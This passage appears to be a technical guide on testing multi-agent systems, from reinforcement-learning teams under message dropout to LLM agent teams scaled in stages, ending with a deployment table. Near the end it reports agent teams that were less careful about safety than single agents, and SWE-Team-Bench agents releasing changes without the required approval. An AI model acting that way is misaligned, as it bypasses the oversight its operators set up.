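The best deletion rate depends on the task. These scores come from two other tasks in the same paper, and higher is better:

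| Task | Deleted in training | Score when all messages arrive | Score at very short range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | 20% | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Simple Reference | 80% | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Simple Adversary | 20% | −6.8 | −27.3 |
| Simple Adversary | 80% | −6.7 | −6.8 |

Training with the message losses expected in deployment may work better than deleting messages at random. The paper tested this with an extended method that also rewards agents for acting on intact messages and penalizes them for acting on unreliable ones. On Simple Reference at medium range, the average score was 73.8 with random deletion in training and 107.5 with range-based losses, but scores varied so widely that the size of the gain is uncertain.

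Training with message dropout also determines what a copy does when it receives no message. That default should depend on which error is worse. If the reward counts every delivery but hardly penalizes collisions, the robots at the doorway will learn to go ahead when they receive no message.

### Predicting the missing messages

A copy can also replace a missing message with an estimate of its contents. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how each agent's observations change between steps. They weight each step by 1 + *A*, or by 0 if that is negative, whereas ordinary training weights all steps equally, including random moves that the agents later stop making. The *advantage*, *A*, measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. A step with an advantage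 of 0.5 therefore counts three times as much as one with −0.5, and a step with −2 doesn't count.

In one task, the first agent knows where the target is and the second knows where both agents are. When no messages arrived, weighting raised the average score from −102.6 to −37.5, compared with about −24 when every message arrived. Across five tasks with at most four agents, weighting helped mainly when fewer than 40% of messages arrived. It didn't help in two tasks because losing every message hardly changed the scores there.

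*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictor to an already trained team without changing the team's policy. The predictor first trains on recordings of games in which no messages were lost, with messages deleted from the recordings. It then trains further on games in which the team relies on its predictions, because prediction errors lead the team into situations that the recordings don't contain. The predictor also estimates how reliable each prediction is, so the policy can give less weight to doubtful ones.

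The test used battles from the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. At 90% message loss, an agent typically goes about ten steps without hearing from a given teammate. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 battles won.

| Team | No loss | 90% loss, with predictor | 90% loss, missing messages ignored | 90% loss, last message reused | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
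| Three units, little teamwork needed | 93.0 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Eight identical units | 81.8 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| Five mixed units | 80.8 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 50.6 |
| Six units in a corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Five units against six | 39.3 | 30.1 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the predictor, the team kept an average of 92.1% of the win rate it had when no messages were lost, compared with 60.1% when it ignored missing messages. In the hardest battle, the team kept only 77% with the predictor, and reusing old messages was worse than having none.

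Predicting missing messages has a drawback that these battles may not reveal. If a copy crashes and stops sending, the predictor may keep supplying the messages that a working copy would have sent. The others could then treat the crash as a partial failure and wait for a copy that is no longer running.

### Learning which messages matter

Some teams can learn to manage with far fewer messages. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a team with unlimited communication. They then estimate each message's value by hiding it, letting the other agents choose again, and comparing the critic's estimates of the team's future reward. Finally, they train the team to suppress messages of little value while keeping each agent's estimates of its own actions close to the original ones. Without the constraint on these estimates, the win rate in one task fell from about 95% to below 30%.

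Zuo and colleagues compared MUTE with five other methods on ten tasks, training each team five times and then removing between 10% and 100% of its messages. In four tasks, rival methods' win rates fell steeply once more than 20% to 30% of messages were missing. In one of these, the StarCraft battle MMM2, the MUTE team still won about 90% of games with close to 80% of messages missing. By then it was sending less than 5% of the original messages, so it had already learned to fight almost without them.

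MUTE did best on MMM2, where the team won roughly 81% of games, averaged over the loss rates. The same average was only about 55% in Hallway, a task in which agents must reach their positions at the same moment. Training had removed 99% of the messages in Hallway, and the team won every game when the remaining 1% arrived. A team that sends few messages may therefore still depend heavily on them.

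The method also removes duplicate messages. When two messages carry the same information, hiding either one makes no difference, and Zuo and colleagues show that training tends to keep exactly one. This saves bandwidth, but it leaves the policy without a backup when an unreliable channel drops the remaining message.

### Planning a few steps ahead

An agent that plans several actions at a time can follow its last plan when messages stop. Koirala and Campbell (2026) use this for robots that have to pass each other in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*. Each robot plans a short series of moves at every step, carries out the first and revises the rest. If no messages arrive, it starts from the previous plan and can adjust it using its own observations, which include only the nearest robot.

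Koirala and Campbell trained the policy on four-robot scenarios without deleting any messages, then tested it with communication switched off for 50%, 75% or 95% of the time steps. In the example runs, all four robots reached their goals without colliding when the loss rate was 75%, but only one did when it was 95%. Over 50 random runs at each loss rate, success fell gradually as the loss increased. An old plan is useful only while the other robots behave roughly as expected, so one long interruption could be worse than many short ones with the same total length.

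### Calculating a guarantee for a small team

For a very small team in a fully known environment, developers can calculate how much a communication limit could reduce performance. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) considers three robots that always know roughly where the others are. Only two of them may exchange exact positions at any moment. The method computes both how the robots should move and which two should communicate.

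It does so by minimizing an upper estimate of a cost *D*, which measures how much the robots' plan relies on information that the limit doesn't let them share. Soudijani and Dimitrova prove that the limit lowers the probability of success by at most

√(1 − e^(−*D*))

If *D* is 0, the limit causes no loss. But the bound rises quickly, allowing a loss of up to 10 percentage points when *D* is 0.01 and 31 points when it is 0.1. The bound is therefore most useful for finding plans with no loss.

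In three of the four test scenarios, the method found a plan that was as good as any with unlimited communication. In the fourth, where the robots had to cross a crowded intersection, the best plan with unlimited communication succeeded 95.8% of the time. No plan that obeyed the limit did as well, but one succeeded 92% of the time. An operator who expects the limit to apply may prefer that plan, because its success rate doesn't depend on extra messages. The calculations took up to three hours for three robots, so the method is far from handling a large population. It also assumes that the chosen pair can always talk, so it doesn't cover random message losses.

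### When success rises as messages disappear

In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained 25 simulated drones to reach a defended target. The drones shared one policy, and during training a critic saw a summary of their observations. In one version, the simulator cut links between drones at random, at a rate that rose gradually from 0 to 60%. Jiang trained each version five times, then repeated the experiment. The table gives the percentage of missions that succeeded.

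| Links cut in the test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with links cut, first experiment | 35 | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Trained with links cut, second experiment | 71 | 71 | 79 | 89 |
| Trained with all links, first experiment | 27 | 23 | 28 | 35 |
| Trained with all links, second experiment | 36 | 34 | 36 | 44 |

The drones trained with missing links succeeded more often as they lost more links in the test. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 31 percentage points, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. Success also rose slightly for drones trained with all their links, so training with missing links may not explain the whole increase.

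Jiang suggests that the training discouraged strategies based on close coordination, and that each drone instead learned to commit to reaching the target and surviving, which may have been a better way to do this task. This hypothesis is untested, and Jiang proposes checking it by measuring how the spread of arrival times changes with the loss rate. A simple hand-written controller that steered towards the target while avoiding threats and other drones succeeded in every mission at every loss rate, which fits the hypothesis.

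If Jiang is right, anyone who needs a joint property has reason to be wary of the rising curve. A mission counted as a success when at least 30% of the original drones were alive at the target at the same time, and drones can meet that condition by flying there independently and staying. Suppose the operator also needs two drones to stay behind and guard the base. If all 25 head for the target, the success rate may keep rising even though no drones are guarding the base. The curve would show that the policy can get enough drones to the target without messages, but not that it can also keep two at the base.

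The drones also received the current loss rate as an input. Deployed copies usually won't know it, so the test should be repeated with that input missing or wrong.

### How to read a dropout curve

A *dropout curve* plots a team's performance against the share of messages removed in a test. It should include the scores with no messages removed and with all messages removed. If these two scores are equal, the task may not require communication, and a flat curve is weak evidence of robustness to message loss.

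The test should also include higher loss rates than those used in training. In Koirala and Campbell's example runs, the robots did well at 75% loss and badly at 95%, so a test that stopped at 75% would not have shown the failure.

Independent losses are not enough either. In *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026), a coordinator sends messages telling four agents on a grid which locations they must visit. The table shows the percentage of locations reached when the coordinator sends each message once and when it sends each message twice. With no losses, the agents reach 96.7% in both cases.

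| Average loss | Pattern | Sent once | Sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Independent | 55.0 | 86.1 |
| 40% | Bursts | 58.3 | 68.3 |
| 80% | Independent | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| 80% | Bursts | 8.3 | 17.5 |

At 40% independent loss, both copies of a message are lost only 16% of the time, so sending it twice gains 31 percentage points. During a burst of losses, both copies are usually lost, and the gain is only ten points. Each test also has to last much longer than a typical burst. In the game of chase, bursts did far less harm than short range, perhaps partly because each game lasted only 25 steps.

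Removing messages doesn't test what happens when they are old or wrong. In another of Bansal and Gangwani's tasks, agents combined their detections of nearby objects. Losing 80% of messages did no harm, but outdated messages cut the accuracy score from 95.8 to 14.0, far below the 95.8 that agents scored without communicating at all.

Finally, the curve should show how often the team violates its requirements. The figures in the next table are invented. In this example, warehouse robots earn one point for each on-time delivery and lose five for each collision.

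| Messages lost | Deliveries on time per 1,000 trips | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 970 | 4 | 950 |
| 25% | 972 | 5 | 947 |
| 50% | 975 | 6 | 945 |
| 75% | 980 | 8 | 940 |

The reward falls by about 1% while collisions double. Robots that receive fewer messages from each other spend less time giving way, so they make more deliveries on time, which offsets half of the penalty for the extra collisions.

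Measuring how often rare violations occur also takes more trials than measuring average reward. With 1,000 trips at each loss rate, a rise from four collisions to eight could easily be due to chance, but the same doubling from 40 to 80 over 10,000 trips is almost certainly a real increase.

### Copies from different training runs

Copies trained together can also develop *conventions*, arbitrary choices that work because every copy makes the same one. The ability to cooperate with a partner from outside the training run is called *zero-shot coordination*. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and three co-authors illustrated the difficulty of this kind of coordination with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, matching on the tenth earns 0.9, and choosing different levers earns nothing.

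Two copies trained together may settle on the third lever and score 1 every time. If copies from another training run settle on the seventh, they will always fail when paired with copies from the first. If each run's copies settle at random on one of the nine best levers, copies from two different runs have a one in nine chance of matching.

The paper's solution, *Other-Play*, randomly relabels equivalent options for one partner during training. A player that always chooses "lever three" then matches its partner only one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. Only one lever pays 0.9, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and both players learn to choose it. They score a tenth of a point less than if they had agreed on another lever, but they can coordinate with partners they didn't train with. The method requires the developer to know which options are equivalent, which is much harder in a warehouse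 than in a game with ten levers.

A population of exact copies doesn't have this problem until someone updates the policy. If two of 20 copies run a new version, 36 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed, or 19%. If ten do, 53% are mixed. Each version may pass every test when paired with itself and still clash with the other, as the models trained on American and Indian driving rules did.

Conventions about what silence means are especially risky when messages may be lost. Suppose the old version sends a message only when something changes, while the new version reports every minute and assumes a copy has crashed if it is silent for a minute. In a mixed population, new copies will take over jobs from old copies that are working normally. A predictor trained on the old version may also fill gaps with messages that the new version would never send.

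Koirala and Campbell ran a related test by including two robots that headed for their goals and ignored the others. The collision rate rose from 3% to 19% in groups of four and from 6% to 19% in groups of eight. Those two robots were uncooperative by design, so the result doesn't show how often robots running two cooperative versions of the policy would collide. To find out, a tester has to run both versions together in the proportions expected during the update, and measure the dropout curve again for each mixture.

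An operator could avoid mixing versions by replacing every copy at once, but starting the copies together brings back the risk that they all make the same choice.

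## Raise the number of copies in stages and decide whether to deploy

A forecast that holds for 12 copies can fail for 200 because the larger population runs into something the forecast left out. Anthropic ran teams of agents that wrote mathematical proofs, and each team shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Measuring how one copy responds to its peers would not have revealed this limit.

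Calculation does predict some effects of size. For example, some groups settle on an opinion reliably only above a certain number of members, and some robot swarms become less reliable as they grow. Those predictions also need checking, so an operator should add copies in stages and compare the results of each stage with a forecast made beforehand.

### Teams whose work stopped fitting together

In August 2026, Anthropic described teams of 10 to 80 agents, with each team given 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. To add code to the main version, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes.

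Agents merged a smaller share of requests as the teams grew, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic found this by also measuring how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Measuring only merged requests would have made Opus 4.8 look good at cooperating. Keeping to separate files may be an advantage on a bad network, but it doesn't work when several parts have to change together.

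All the games were poor, so a high merge rate didn't mean a good product. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

### Groups that did worse than one coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents share something scarce, with a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every user's request. The paper tested 77 scenarios across four environments, and the teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the percentage of the best possible outcome, and the third shows the percentage of patients handled successfully.

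| What the agents shared | Coordinator | Team with messages | What helped | Team with that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | A lead with no jobs of its own, told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| A queue of code changes before a release | 92% | 81% | A lead, a stated order of priority, and dropping the last change | 97% |
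| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on news from other callers | 95.3% |
| A group order or booking | Met a particular user's request about twice as often as teams | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages | Rescued 73% of failed runs, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them |

When teams shared the budget, many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. That is an average of about 2.6 active agents per small team and 1.6 per large one. The large teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

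The group orders failed in a way that a network log would not show. Other agents had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the request had reached that agent's context, the text it works from, by checkout in only 47% to 67%. An unread message has the same effect as a late one, so a tester should record what a copy had read when it acted, as well as what the network delivered.

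More messages weren't always better, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message each other directly, and 81% of the time when they couldn't but could still read shared patient notes.

These agents served users with competing wishes, so the results may be too pessimistic for copies that all work for one operator. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so even a single measurement is expensive.

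### Cooperation in groups of 4 to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a way to study large groups with fewer model calls. They asked three small models to describe a strategy for a game and then turn it into a program. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and others for a selfish one. They generated 512 programs for each combination of model, type of strategy and game, or 9,216 in total. They could then run groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs without calling the models again.

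They used three games in which each player gains by contributing less, but everyone suffers if too few contribute. In the public goods game, a player either keeps one point or contributes it. Contributions double, and all *n* players share the result equally. Contributing therefore returns 2/*n* points to the player, a net loss of 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

In one experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users whose programs scored higher. They ran 2,000 rounds of copying and measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total score) to 100% (the best).

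| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a forest that regrows if players hold back | 91% | 15% |

Selfish programs took over in the large groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation lasts longer in small groups because some small groups happen to contain only cooperative members, and these groups score well and attract imitators. If half the users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four is entirely cooperative, but practically no group of 64 is.

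An operator who runs one fixed policy doesn't face this kind of copying, so another test by Willis and colleagues is more relevant. It mixed each model's cooperative and selfish programs in fixed proportions. In groups of four, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the most reliable model in the forest game and did well in every mixture. In groups of 64, it reached only 50% even when every program was meant to serve the group. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini still did well at that size, so someone who had tested only groups of four would have chosen the wrong model.

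The programs saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't send messages. The experiment therefore covers the effect of group size, but not the effect of losing messages that a policy has learned to use.

### What 1,000 agents did with a shared record

In November 2026, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers. Each agent had its own small virtual machine, which removed the limit that had stopped the 100-agent runs.

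The agents used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Martin explains that such a database can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. The agents also had a head start from a proof Anthropic published in September. They received 47 already proved results and 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate steps. Early attempts at the September proof failed because agents lost track of each other's work, until Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which pieces were ready to work on.

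The run is good evidence that a very large population can divide up a task when every copy can look up the current state of the work. It is weak evidence about degraded communication, because the database gave the agents the information they would lack if messages were lost. Mistakes and duplicated work also do little harm in proofs. Lean rejects a wrong step before anyone builds on it, and two helpers that prove the same statement waste only time, whereas two copies that pay the same refund lose money. All requests to the database passed through one gateway, so a fault there could have cut off all 1,000 agents at once.

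To learn how such a team behaves when communication degrades, a tester could disconnect 50 agents from the database for ten minutes, or give them an hour-old copy of it. The tester would then count duplicated tasks and check whether the agents recovered after reconnecting.

Copies may fail to pool what they know even when communication works perfectly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

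### Choosing the stages and the measurements

The first stage should be a single copy doing the whole job, because a team may not be worth its cost. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams of coding agents cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, and only one of four differences in score was statistically significant. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports effects ranging from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, depending heavily on the task.

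After that, tripling the number of copies at each stage is a reasonable default. The operator should add a stage on either side of any limit that the calculations predict, such as a delay that 15 copies tolerate and 16 don't. The work per copy should stay the same, since otherwise an effect of workload could be mistaken for an effect of the number of copies. Each stage needs runs with no message loss, the expected loss, about twice the expected loss, and some copies cut off completely.

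A clean result at one stage can be weak evidence about the next. If ten copies run for 100 days without any two of them clashing, the true rate could still be as high as three clashes per 100 days, at 95% confidence. One hundred copies form 4,950 pairs, 110 times the 45 pairs that ten copies form. If every pair is equally likely to clash, 100 copies could therefore have more than three clashes a day.

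Besides output, the operator should measure how many copies take part, how often the population breaks each joint requirement and how the copies behave. A team can produce better output than a single agent while behaving worse, as *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) attributes much of the gap in behavior to diffusion of responsibility, since agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Having agents criticize each other's work didn't reliably help.

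### Stopping rules and the deployment table

The operator should write down two kinds of limit before the run. Breaking a requirement that protects people or money stops the run immediately. A result outside the forecast's margin of error stops the move to the next stage, even if it is better than expected, because the forecast is missing something.

The operator also needs a rule for what copies do when they are cut off. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), four or five agents had to fix software together, with the evidence and the power to approve changes divided among them. When the approving agent couldn't verify a change, some teams waited until they ran out of turns, and others released the change without approval. Either could be the right default for a particular task, but the operator should choose one and test whether the copies follow it.

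The table below applies this to the copies that pay refunds from a shared list. Each copy now makes up to four attempts to enter "paid" on the list. If all four fail, its claim on the case expires and another copy pays the refund again. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being lost, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000, regardless of the number of copies.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
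|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A joint property with a numerical limit | At most 30 in 10,000 refunds go out twice, with up to 20% message loss |
| Forecast | A number for each size and loss rate, written before the run | 0 without loss, 1 at 10% loss and 16 at 20% loss, at every size |
| Result | A count for each size and loss rate | See the next table |
| Margin | The limit minus the highest rate that fits the count | 4 in 10,000 for 60 copies at 20% loss |
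| Default action when cut off | What a copy does when it can't reach the others or the shared record | It claims no cases and pays nothing |
| Who may stop the run | Named people, and an automatic rule that works without them | The finance manager on duty, or a program that stops renewing the copies' work permits once the limit is reached |

These invented results show how many of 10,000 refunds went out twice:

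| Copies | No loss | 10% loss | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for every size | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 200 | 8 | 9 | 41 |

A count of 17 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26 in 10,000, which leaves a margin of 4. The operator can deploy 60 copies but not 200. If the operator had tested only under normal conditions, with the usual 10% loss, it would have approved 200 copies.

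Even in the "no loss" column, eight refunds went out twice, because 200 copies slowed the list down and some "paid" entries arrived after the claims had expired. Resending entries at 20% loss slowed the list further. A good repair would be for the payment system to refuse a second payment for the same case number, so that meeting the requirement no longer depends on messages. The operator would then repeat the stages, with an extra column for burst losses.

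### Changes that void the result

An approval covers only the population that the operator tested. Five kinds of change void it:

- **Model version.** A more capable model isn't automatically a safe replacement. Jones found no clear trend with capability in the safety gap between one agent and a team, and Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.
- **Number of copies.** The approval ends at the largest size tested. Removing copies can void it too, if the task needs a minimum number on duty.
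- **Network.** This includes who can reach whom, the servers they share and the way they divide up work. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the software company Cursor returned to a task that its earlier swarm had struggled with, building the database program SQLite from scratch. *Cursor Agent Swarms* compares the old and new methods of coordination with the same model, and merge conflicts fell from over 70,000 to under 1,000.
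- **Memory.** This includes how many past encounters a copy remembers.
- **Message loss.** This includes the pattern of losses and the length of delays, not just the average rate.

After any of these changes, the operator should make a new forecast and repeat at least the smallest and full-size stages. If the results of either don't match the forecast, the operator should also repeat the stages in between to find where the population's behaviour starts to differ from it.
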